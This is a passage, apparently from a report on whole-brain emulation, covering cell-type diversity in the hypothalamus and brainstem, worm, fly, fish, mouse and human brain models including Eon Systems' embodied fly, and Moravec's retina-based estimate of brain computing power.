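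The hypothalamus and brainstem contain dozens of nuclei, many with an identifiable function, and no single circuit accounts for most of their neurons. A few thousand neurons in a rodent's medulla start each breath. About 20,000 in the mouse hypothalamus track the time of day, using genes whose proteins build up over several hours and then switch those same genes off. In humans, around 70,000 neurons in the hypothalamus release hypocretin, a peptide (a small protein-like signalling molecule) that stabilises wakefulness. People who lose most of these cells develop narcolepsy and fall asleep abruptly during the day.

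In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson showed that a small group of such cells can trigger eating in mice. The neurons release a peptide called AGRP and become more active when the animal is short of food. The researchers used a virus to give these neurons a light-sensitive channel and placed an optical fibre above the part of the hypothalamus that contains them. When they turned on the light, well-fed mice began to eat voraciously within minutes.

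Activating about 800 AGRP neurons with light, roughly one in 90,000 of the neurons in a mouse's brain, was enough to make mice eat. They ate more when more of the cells responded to the light or when the flashes came faster. The light made them eat rather than drink, and it worked the first time, without training. Stimulating another group of neurons, intermingled with the AGRP cells, reduced how much the mice ate.

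The 800 cells act as a kind of switch for eating, while finding, chewing and swallowing food involve circuits elsewhere. Two groups reported in 2005 that adult mice stop eating if experimenters kill their AGRP neurons, although newborn mice somehow adapt to the loss.

A connectome would leave out much of what controls AGRP neurons in the hypothalamus. Their activity depends on hormones in the blood, whose levels vary with how much fat the body has stored and how recently the animal ate. The neurons release a peptide, AGRP, that can increase appetite for many hours. An emulator therefore has to model the peptide, the hormones, and some version of the body that produces those hormones.

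### Where the variety lies

Researchers can now check whether the small nuclei contain most of the brain's types of neuron. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) covers the whole mouse brain. The team grouped cells by gene activity, as in the surveys of the cortex. They started with about 7 million cells from 317 mice and kept some 4 million that passed quality checks. Because this method loses each cell's location, they also cut another brain into 59 thin sections, measured 500 genes in place, and matched the cells to the groups.

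The result was 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 are neurons. The team arranged most of the neurons in the following families, which overlap slightly.

| Family of neurons in the mouse | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the same areas, the striatum and nearby structures | 1,051 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and the neighbouring habenula | 148 |
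| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain: excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum: inhibitory neurons | 1,040 |

The last three families don't overlap with one another, and together they make up 74% of the neuronal clusters. (The extended amygdala is a set of nuclei at the base of the forebrain that help control fear, stress and sexual behaviour.)

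Kimberly Siletti and colleagues similarly surveyed the human brain, using postmortem tissue from three people. According to the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy*, they sampled more than 3 million cell nuclei from about 100 sites and sorted them into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Siletti told Axios that the team was a little surprised to find many more types of neuron in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cortex (*New brain map reveals thousands of cell types*, 2023).

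Much of this variety was in cells from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. On the team's map of gene activity, most kinds of neuron formed separate groups, but these cells were scattered across the middle, and the team called them "splatter neurons". They made up less than a tenth of the sampled cells but accounted for 1,145 of the 3,313 subclusters. One small site in the pons, which relays signals about taste, breathing and temperature, had 147 subclusters, though some of its cells had probably come from neighbouring nuclei. The pattern was much the same in different donors, so it is unlikely to be noise.

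Cell-type variety seems to be concentrated in structures with few neurons. Age doesn't explain this very well, because the cerebellum and basal ganglia are also ancient and have far fewer types than the brainstem. The number of separate inborn functions is probably a better explanation. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in a single cortical area than in many individual nuclei of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The total across these nuclei is high because there are so many of them, and because many of their cell types occur in only one small place.

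The types in these regions are also closely related. Yao and colleagues found that two clusters from the hypothalamus usually differ in fewer genes than two from the cortex, thalamus or cerebellum. A modeller could perhaps adapt a model of one hypothalamic neuron many times, which would be much easier than building a model for each of 1,400 clusters from scratch. But a difference in very few genes can matter a great deal if one of them encodes the peptide that a neuron releases.

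About 79% of the mouse clusters had at least one active peptide gene, in many combinations. Neurons also combine faster-acting transmitters. Of the 39 dopamine clusters in the main midbrain group, 35 also had the genes to release glutamate, GABA or both. A model that gave each neuron a single transmitter would misrepresent nearly all of these dopamine clusters.

The true number of types in the brainstem may be even higher. Large neurons there often die when researchers separate the tissue, and Yao's team had to add samples to recover some of the missing types. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the mix of cells changes over short distances.

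Newer atlases are more detailed, starting with the basal ganglia. Johansen and colleagues combined 1.8 million nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets, defined 61 cell types, including supporting cells, and matched most of the 61 types to mouse types. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* brings together a wider collection of studies, covering 17.4 million cells, 16.1 million of them human. The same consortium is extending this work to the whole brain. Its third public data release, which the Allen Institute (2026) dates to November 10, includes samples from 1,018 donors.

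### Kinds of neuron in flies, mice and humans

Counts so far suggest that the number of neuron types grows more slowly than the number of neurons. If both grew at the same rate, a human brain would have several million types.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Types | How researchers defined a type | Neurons per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly, brain | 139,255 | 8,453 | shape and wiring | 16 |
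| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 11,691 | shape and wiring | 14 |
| Mouse, brain | about 70 million | 5,205 | gene activity | about 13,000 |
| Human, brain | about 86 billion | 3,313, including non-neuronal cells | gene activity | at least 26 million |

The figures for the female fly come from *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024), and those for the male from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025). The male totals differ very slightly from those announced with the finished map in 2026.

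The fly counts in the table use a different definition of neuron type from the human counts, so the table does not show that a fly has more kinds of neuron than a person. Schlegel and colleagues treat a group of neurons as a type if each one is more similar to cells in another fly's brain than to any other cell in its own. They chose this rule after failing to find about a third of the types that researchers had proposed from an earlier, partial map. The rule works because flies are wired so similarly that a neuron in one fly usually has an obvious counterpart in another.

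If two neurons have the same active genes, but one connects to cells that move the legs and the other to cells that move the wings, they are two types by wiring and probably one by gene activity. Two neurons that have the same shape and partners but release different peptides are one type by wiring and probably two by gene activity. The fly rule might not even make sense for a human cortex, because learning and chance give each person's neurons different partners, and many cells would have no counterpart in anybody else.

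Cell types in the fly also vary widely in how many neurons they contain. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* reports that most of the newly found types in the fly's visual system have 10 to 100 cells, because copies of the same neuron cover different parts of the visual field. The fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, already has the kind of repetition that the scale view predicts for larger brains.

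Mouse and human counts are easier to compare, since both use gene activity, but the lower human count almost certainly doesn't mean that the human brain has fewer types. Yao's team profiled about 5% of the cells in a mouse brain, and Siletti's team profiled about 0.002% of those in a human brain. If Siletti's team had sampled evenly, a human type with 10,000 cells would have contributed, on average, a fifth of a cell to the data. They concentrated on chosen sites, which improved their chances of finding such a type, but they must have missed many rare ones.

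The number of cell types also depends on how finely researchers divide the data. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* reviews a series of studies of one group of inhibitory cortical neurons, in which the number of gene-based types often doubled or tripled from one study to the next. In flies, the definitions seem to be becoming more stable. Berg and colleagues revised the types of only about 4% of the neurons in the female map, whereas researchers revised more than 44% of the types in the partial map after an earlier comparison.

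Even a large correction to the number of human types would leave the scale view well supported on this point. If humans had 50,000 types, about ten times the mouse count, the number of neurons would still have grown from mouse to human by a factor a hundred times larger than the number of types (*K* in the earlier formula *Ka* + *Nb*). Nobody can draw the same conclusion about the step from fly to mouse until someone counts the types in both animals by the same rule.

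### Learning from scratch and inborn circuits

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote the 2023 essay about the oxytocin neurons, offers an explanation for why so few neurons come in so many kinds. He divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions with innate circuitry. A region learns from scratch, in his sense, if its output becomes useful to the animal only through learning, as with an artificial network that starts with random connection strengths. Its learning rule and general layout can still be innate.

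Byrnes puts the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia on the learning side, which together make up about 96% of the human brain by volume. On the other side are the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply reflexes, drives, and the signals of good and bad outcomes that train everything else. He compares them to the ordinary code that surrounds the learning algorithm in a machine learning program, where each piece has its own purpose. He thinks that, as a rule of thumb, evolution adds a function by adding new kinds of neuron, synapse or receptor, while learning adds one by changing the strength of synapses.

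The atlases fit this rather well. Yao's team suggests that the lower part of the mouse brain mainly handles survival and has many dedicated cell types, while the upper part handles learning and flexible behaviour. In 1976 Lars-Magnus Bjursten and colleagues described cats whose cortex they had removed soon after birth. The cats still ate, groomed themselves, found their way around and mated, and a female raised kittens. In cats, then, inborn circuits below the cortex can evidently support quite a lot of ordinary behaviour.

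The boundary is less clear than in Byrnes's short version. In Yao's atlas, neurons of the extended amygdala closely resemble those at the front of the hypothalamus, although Byrnes places the amygdala on the learning side. Berg and colleagues cite work showing that among mice that have never mated, females care for pups and males kill them. A group of inhibitory neurons in the amygdala that differs between the sexes controls which behaviour occurs. This group looks much more like part of an inborn circuit than a learned one.

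A larger doubt is that the cortex might start with more than a learning rule. Anthony Zador argues that much behaviour is innate, and his group's experiment with handwritten digits suggests that the genome can encode wiring rules that give a network useful skills before any training. Byrnes could answer that the innate digging of Zador's deer mice comes from drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with the cortex learning the details. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for most innate behaviours. The cell-type counts can't settle the matter either, because a region with few cell types could still have detailed inborn wiring.

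Some critics also reject Byrnes's argument that the genome limits the number of cell types, because genes act in combination. Some neurons do switch on random sets of surface proteins, which help them tell their own branches from those of other cells. Byrnes replies that if 30 genes switched on and off at random produced a billion combinations, researchers would need to understand 30 switches rather than a billion types. That seems right if the switches act independently, but it is much less reassuring if they interact.

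His view is in some ways bad news for brain emulation. He thinks a neuron's useful contribution may be very simple, like a transistor's in a computer chip, but that nobody can identify it without understanding what the surrounding circuit is for. Modellers who study single neurons are less sure that the contribution is simple, and they worry that small errors would add up across a whole brain.

### The last one per cent

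A model of only the human cortex and cerebellum would include about 99% of the brain's neurons. But it would leave out at least a third of the cell types in Siletti's count, because splatter neurons alone account for 35% of the subclusters. In the mouse, where the sampling was much better, the same model would leave out nearly three-quarters of the neuronal types.

Multiplying by neuron number can therefore underestimate or overestimate how many cell models a brain emulation needs. Extrapolating from the cerebellum would suggest that a handful could cover the entire brain, while extrapolating from the taste and breathing relay in the pons would suggest far too many. The largest errors per neuron are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, because splatter neurons number fewer than a billion but form more than 1,100 subclusters, while the other 85 billion neurons and all the supporting cells form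 about 2,200.

A test that weights all neurons equally would also miss these errors. If a team scored its mouse model by the percentage of neurons whose firing it predicted correctly, getting Aponte's 800 hunger neurons wrong would lower the score by about a thousandth of a percentage point, even though the model might then never eat. To notice this, the team would have to run the model for simulated hours with a body that used up energy and check whether it looked for food.

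Two things make the last one per cent easier. The human hypothalamus has a volume of only about 4 cubic centimetres, so scanning it would take about a three-hundredth of the imaging needed for a whole brain. Many of its circuits are also old enough that mice share them, so researchers can study living cells in mice and then look for matching cells in a human scan.

Matching cells in different species don't always behave identically, though. Johansen's team found that in each type of basal ganglia cell, the activity of thousands of genes differed at least twofold between at least one pair of primate species. The gene for the main opioid receptor marks particular patches of the striatum in rodents but not in primates. A human emulation with receptors placed according to the mouse pattern could have the right cells and connections and still respond wrongly to the brain's own opioids, which affect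 pain and pleasure.

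## What models of worm, fly, fish, mouse and human brains have shown

Size is probably not the main obstacle to emulating a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published the wiring of these neurons in 1986, after about fifteen years of work. An ordinary laptop can run a model of a network that small, yet no model does most of what a worm does. Supercomputers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but those models match real brains only in rough statistics.

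### The worm

OpenWorm, an open project started in 2011, is the best-known attempt to model the worm. Its contributors simulate the animal at several levels, from ion channels up to a body that pushes against water. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the contributors had recordings from living cells for only a few of the ion channels and had to estimate the rest from related channels in other animals. The virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell, find a comfortable temperature or learn. In the version published in 2018, signals travelled from its neurons to its body, but no sensory signals travelled back.

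BAAIWorm, which a team in Beijing published in 2024, adds feedback from the body and its surroundings to the nervous system. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, inside a body with 96 muscles. The team matched five neurons to electrical recordings and set the properties of the others by grouping them with similar neurons. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in real worms. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as real ones do. But many different synapse settings could produce the same correlations, so the match doesn't show that the team found the right ones.

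In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts how signals flow. They used light to switch on single neurons in living worms while recording the others, and measured how one neuron affected another in 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring would not predict, because worm neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift to cells that those neurons don't touch. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, and as of 2025 no simulation included them.

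The worm's small size also makes it harder to measure in some ways. To record electrically from a neuron, researchers have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still, so they can study only a few cells at a time and can't watch it behave. In a crawling worm, the neurons shift and deform, so they are hard to follow under a microscope. Combining data from several worms is also risky, because 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

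Another approach is to learn from recordings alone, without using the wiring. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on the activity of 284 worms and could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, and the resulting model would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

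A complete wiring diagram and more than enough computing power have clearly not been sufficient to emulate the worm's brain, but this doesn't prove that emulating larger brains is hopeless. Worms may be harder to model than their size suggests, because they rely heavily on signals outside synapses and most of their neurons don't spike. Another reason for the lack of success may be that few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

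### One kind of neuron for a whole fly brain

A fly has over 400 times as many neurons as a worm, yet its best-known model is much simpler. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and gave every one of them the same properties. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that follows two equations:

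*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*₀)

τ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input from its synapses. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, there is a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, and then the *g* of each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between them. The jump is upwards if the first neuron's transmitter is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. Software predicted the transmitters from the microscope images. A neuron fires when *v* reaches −45 millivolts, and then resets. These equations imply that a resting neuron will fire if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver signals at once.

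The team fitted only the 0.275 and took all the other numbers from the scan or earlier studies. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a motor neuron, MN9, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

In the model, sugar activated between 45 and 455 neurons, depending on the strength of the stimulus. These included all ten cell types that earlier experiments had linked to the start of feeding. The team then used light to activate 106 cell types in real flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. It moved for 10 of the 11 types the model had predicted, and for four others it had not.

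That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. The percentage slightly overstates the model's skill, because most cell types have no effect on the proboscis and guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false positive.

Some predictions were surprising, such as that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding. Researchers had thought these neurons helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies responded less to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

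Grooming is a fairer test of the model than feeding, which the team had used to set its one free parameter. Stimulating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activated the known grooming circuit in the model and very little else that could drive the same output. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell in that circuit, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

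The model got 91% of the 164 predictions the team could check right, or 84% if the activation experiment is excluded. The exact wiring clearly matters. Sugar activated MN9 in every trial with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 trials when the team shuffled the connection strengths.

This is good evidence for the scale view, because the female fly brain has 8,453 types of neuron, yet one cell model was enough to predict a lot about two of its circuits. However, both circuits produce short, inborn responses, and most of the predictions were about which neurons become active, not exactly when.

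The model failed to predict the roles of two cell types, Phantom and Usnea. In real flies, Phantom triggers feeding, probably by silencing a neuron that normally inhibits the feeding circuit. The model missed this effect because its neurons fire only when something stimulates them, so the inhibiting neuron was already silent. When Shiu and colleagues blocked the processing of neuropeptides in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if those cells were silent. This suggests that Usnea depends on neuropeptide signals, which the model does not include.

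The problem with Phantom would be far more serious in a human brain. The basal ganglia and the cerebellum both act partly by pausing constant inhibition. The fly model's neurons could not do this, however large the computer, because they had no background firing to pause. Adding that firing to the code would be easy, but somebody would have to find out how fast each kind of cell fires at rest. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues noted that nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron firing at its natural resting rate.

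The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical contacts, neurons that don't spike, hunger and other internal states, and learning.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues dropped the assumption that all neurons are alike. In 2024 they published a model of the fly's motion-detecting system, with about 45,000 neurons of 64 types in 721 repeating columns. They gave each type its own electrical properties and each kind of connection its own strength. The model had 734 adjustable numbers, about one for every 60 neurons, which they set by training the network to detect movement in film clips. The trained neurons responded much as real ones do, including those that respond most strongly to movement in one direction.

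Repetition helped here, as people who stress scale would expect, but the training only worked because biologists already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody could train a model of a brainstem nucleus this way without knowing what the nucleus does.

### A fly brain in a borrowed body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and eats. Eon's co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross announced it in a post that Human Progress also published as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The post gives the accuracy of Shiu's model as 95%, which matches the result of the activation experiment, but the accuracy across all the tests was 91%. In a passage that Futurism quoted, he argued that "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind" if a simulated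 fly brain can now close the loop from sensation to movement.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that another group had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. Taste and "dust" in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. After 15 milliseconds of simulated brain activity, the program reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and passes it to the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

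Two kinds of neuron in the brain model supply a signal for steering and another supplies forward speed, but separate software controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They used only a handful of these command neurons, while a real fly has more than a thousand. Eon Systems describes the activity of the visual system as "decorative" for now, since it has little effect on what the fly does.

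The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome without changing the video much. The script would make the body groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk. The objection seems fair, because the body model can already walk and groom on command.

Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a related point with what they called a "digital sphinx". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success, to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. A walking body is therefore weak evidence that the brain model attached to it is right, at least when a trained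 network connects them.

How far this applies to Eon's fly depends on how the company built it. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links chosen by hand. Eon published no comparison with a scrambled version of the brain model, the control that made Shiu's 2024 results convincing. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

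The demonstration closed a loop, but most of the skill came from outside the brain model, so it doesn't establish the condition in Wissner-Gross's argument. Even a perfect emulation of a fly brain wouldn't include the kinds of cell that mice have and flies don't.

The male fly connectome of September 2026, mapped by HHMI's Janelia campus and partners including Google Research, covers the nerve cord together with the brain. The cord contains the circuits that turn commands into leg movements, so modellers can now try to drive a virtual body through the fly's own wiring instead of using borrowed movements.

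Most of the demonstrations that followed were easier, with people connecting the fly connectome to the games Doom and Minecraft and to a robot. Mineault explains that some of them trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, while others adjusted the strengths of its connections with the methods engineers use for artificial neural networks. In both cases, the training can produce most of the behaviour. Running the same training on a shuffled connectome would show how much the fly's wiring contributed.

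### Fish with activity but no finished map

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for flies but can't record all their neurons at once. In larval zebrafish, they have recorded from most of the brain, but the connectome still needed proofreading in 2025. Finishing it mainly takes labour, so size is an obstacle here, though probably a temporary one.

Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues traced about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish, in a part of the brainstem that helps hold the eyes in position. They built a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by synapse counts, and compared it with recordings from 20 other fish. The model correctly predicted how strongly the activity of each group of neurons depends on where the eyes point. Like the fly results, this suggests that synapse counts explain much of how an inborn circuit works, here in a vertebrate.

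Another model, simZFish, is based on recordings and behaviour instead of a connectome. It reproduces the reflex that makes a fish swim to stay in place when its surroundings seem to drift. The team compared the model's activity and swimming with those of real fish, then put the model in a robot, which held its position in flowing water using only vision.

A third group recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours and trained a network to predict the activity directly from the video. Its predictions were good over short intervals and worse over longer ones. Adding recordings from two other fish to the training didn't help, although one failed attempt is only weak evidence against such pooling. Researchers are mapping the first fish's wiring, so they should eventually be able to test whether knowing it improves the predictions.

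### Mouse and human models reached full size first

Computers could simulate the number of neurons in a mouse's cortex long before anyone had mapped a fly's brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several early examples from IBM's C2 simulator, including a 2007 model of 8 million simplified neurons with 6,300 synapses each, or about 50 billion synapses in total. By 2009, C2 had run a model on the scale of a cat's cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons.

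In 2025 a team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, about as many neurons as the 2007 model but only half the synapses. Its advance was to simulate neurons in biophysical detail, where the earlier model had used very simple ones.

The table shows where the wiring in the larger models came from and what the teams compared those models with. Feng, Lyu and colleagues, who built the largest model in the table, reported the figures for Fugaku in *CerebroSim* (2026).

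| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Source of wiring | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat touch cortex, Blue Brain Project (2024) | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Connects branches that pass close together, then prunes | Activity in living animals, at rest and during whisker movement |
| Mouse V1, Allen Institute (2020) | about 230,000 | – | Estimates for each cell type and layer | Recorded firing rates and preferences for the angle and direction of moving stripes |
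| Whole mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Estimates, as no full map exists | Speed and efficiency of the computation |
| Human cerebellum, K computer (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Average densities and distances from anatomy | Firing rates in animals, at rest and during a reflex eye movement |
| Human brain, Digital Twin Brain (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Brain scans of living people | Brain scans and ratings of emotional pictures |
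| Human brain, CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Brain scans of living people | Speed and efficiency of the computation |

The Allen Institute's model of mouse V1 is probably the best-tested cortical model. It has about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by simpler ones that keep the model's edge from distorting the results. Independent experiments later partly confirmed its predictions about wiring. But another study found that it didn't match recordings of how current flows through the cortical layers, so the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas. A model can therefore match firing rates quite well and still route its signals wrongly.

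To fill gaps in the data for its large model of one part of the young rat's touch cortex, the Blue Brain Project borrowed measurements from mice, adult rats and neighbouring areas. The team also tested the model partly with whisker movements, which mainly engage a different area. If cortex is fairly uniform, most of this borrowing may do little harm, but the project can't count as evidence for this, because it assumed some uniformity from the start.

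The cerebellum model is consistent with the idea that the cerebellum is a simple repeated circuit, since its designers could specify 68 billion neurons from a short list of cell types and distances. During the simulated eye reflex, its Purkinje cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 that researchers have measured in various animals. Many incorrect models would also pass this loose test.

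*Digital Twin Brain* describes a model of the whole human brain that uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons throughout. The team divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, with about two million neurons in each on average, and used scans to estimate how many neurons each cube has and which cubes connect. Each simulated neuron receives 1,000 synapses if it is in the cortex and 100 if it is in the brainstem or cerebellum. The team then tuned the model to brain scans of people looking at pictures. After tuning, the simulated and real signals correlated at 0.75 across the cortex, and a readout from the model predicted people's emotional ratings with a correlation of 0.66.

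Those signals are averages over huge numbers of neurons, so many different networks could produce them. The model also lacks the small, specialised circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its brainstem neurons differ from its cortical neurons mainly in how many connections they have and where those connections go.

Feng and colleagues simulated 100 trillion synapses in 2026, using 11.2 million processor cores of a supercomputer in Shenzhen. One way they saved memory was to recreate synapses by formula when needed instead of storing them. This works because the scans constrain only the general pattern of connections, and a repeatable random process can fill in the rest. An emulation of a particular person couldn't use this method for connections shaped by experience, because no formula would reproduce them.

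So the lack of a map, rather than of computing power, has held back the mouse and human models, and brain size matters a great deal for mapping. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion to proofread the map. Better tracing software may since have cut the proofreading cost sharply. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years. Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

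### Inborn and learned wiring

The methods that worked on flies might not work on mice, even with a mouse connectome. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and drives much of what a fly brain does, whereas learning drives much of the function of mammalian cortex. Shiu and colleagues relied on the similarity between flies' wiring when they tested a model of one fly's brain on other flies, but a copy of one person's memories couldn't be tested on somebody else.

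Inborn circuits can probably also be emulated from a less precise scan. A feeding reflex has to work in every fly despite small differences between flies, so it should tolerate some error in the strength of each synapse. A memory may depend on modest changes in strength at particular synapses, which a simple count of synapses could miss. The fly could therefore be a poor test case for emulating the cortex, even if every cortical area uses the same circuit.

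Flies learn too, so the contrast isn't absolute. Males court less after females reject them, and genetically identical flies can have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left. Researchers could teach a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain and see whether a model built from the scan also avoids the smell. This test would be close to the standard for an insect emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, and none of the fly models described here has passed such a test.

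Mammalian cortex is also similar in many ways from one animal to the next. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice. They then kept its shared core fixed and retrained only the parts that linked the core to each new mouse. The resulting network predicted a new mouse's activity better than one trained on that mouse alone. This is a simulation, but it suggests that learning doesn't make each mouse's visual cortex so different that it has to be modelled from scratch.

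The fly model left out neuropeptides and steady background activity, both of which the hypothalamus and brainstem depend on heavily. This limits its use as a guide to these regions, even though much of their wiring is inborn, as it is in flies.

### Carrying over rules instead of circuits

Zanichelli and colleagues plan to learn rules in small animals and apply them to a mammal's own connectome. This avoids part of this problem, because it matters less whether genes or experience produced the structure. If researchers knew how a synapse's size and receptors set its strength, the same rule could apply to an inborn reflex and to a memory.

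Researchers would start by recording a worm, fish or fly, stimulating its neurons to find out which ones affect which, and then mapping the wiring and as many of the molecules as possible in the same animal. They could then remove one kind of detail at a time from a model and see whether its predictions got worse. This would be a much better way to choose a level of detail than the current mix of habit and guesswork.

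An experiment on fly courtship shows why they stress stimulating and silencing neurons. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and filmed the flies courting. They then trained an artificial network on the films, switching off the unit that matched whichever type was silenced in the fly. They used no recordings of brain activity in training, but the network's units still had a correlation of 0.35 with the activity of the corresponding neurons. This modest correlation suggests that training on interventions can help a model capture the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

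The plan's main weakness is that a rule may not hold in cells unlike those it came from. The rule linking the size of layer 5 neurons to their ion channels held in nine other mammals but failed in humans, and a rule from flies or fish would have to hold across much larger differences.

Researchers can check some of this well before anyone maps a whole mouse brain. They could take a rule from flies or fish, apply it to the wiring of the MICrONS block of mouse cortex and compare the predicted activity with the recordings from the same tissue. The block has few molecular labels, so testing rules that depend on receptors would require new samples. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording from mouse neurons and then labelling the receptors in the same cells, to find the smallest set of markers that predicts how a synapse behaves.

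## How far estimates of computing power depend on the region chosen

Several teams have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but only by making each neuron very simple. To estimate the computing power a more realistic model would need, people usually take a well-understood piece of nervous system, work out how much computing power would reproduce it, and scale up. The estimate depends on which piece they start from and whether they scale up by neuron count, synapse count or volume.

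### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec's 1998 essay, the source of the genome argument, also contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood the retina fairly well and robot vision programs did some of the same work. About a million fibres carry signals from the retina to the brain, and Moravec treated each one as reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second:

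1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated the retina's computing power at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to have 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

Scaling the same retinal estimate by neuron count gives less than a hundredth of Moravec's figure. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain has 86 billion, or 860 times as many. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 860 gives 860,000 MIPS for the whole brain.

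Moravec himself used neuron counts in the 1980s and got 10 trillion operations per second, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His estimate rose only tenfold, so his earlier multiplier must have been about 10,000, well above the 860 that current counts give.

He explained the switch more fully in 1998. Two small neurons cost an animal about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. (Those 50 would have only 2,500 synapses in total, so he wasn't simply counting synapses by another name.)

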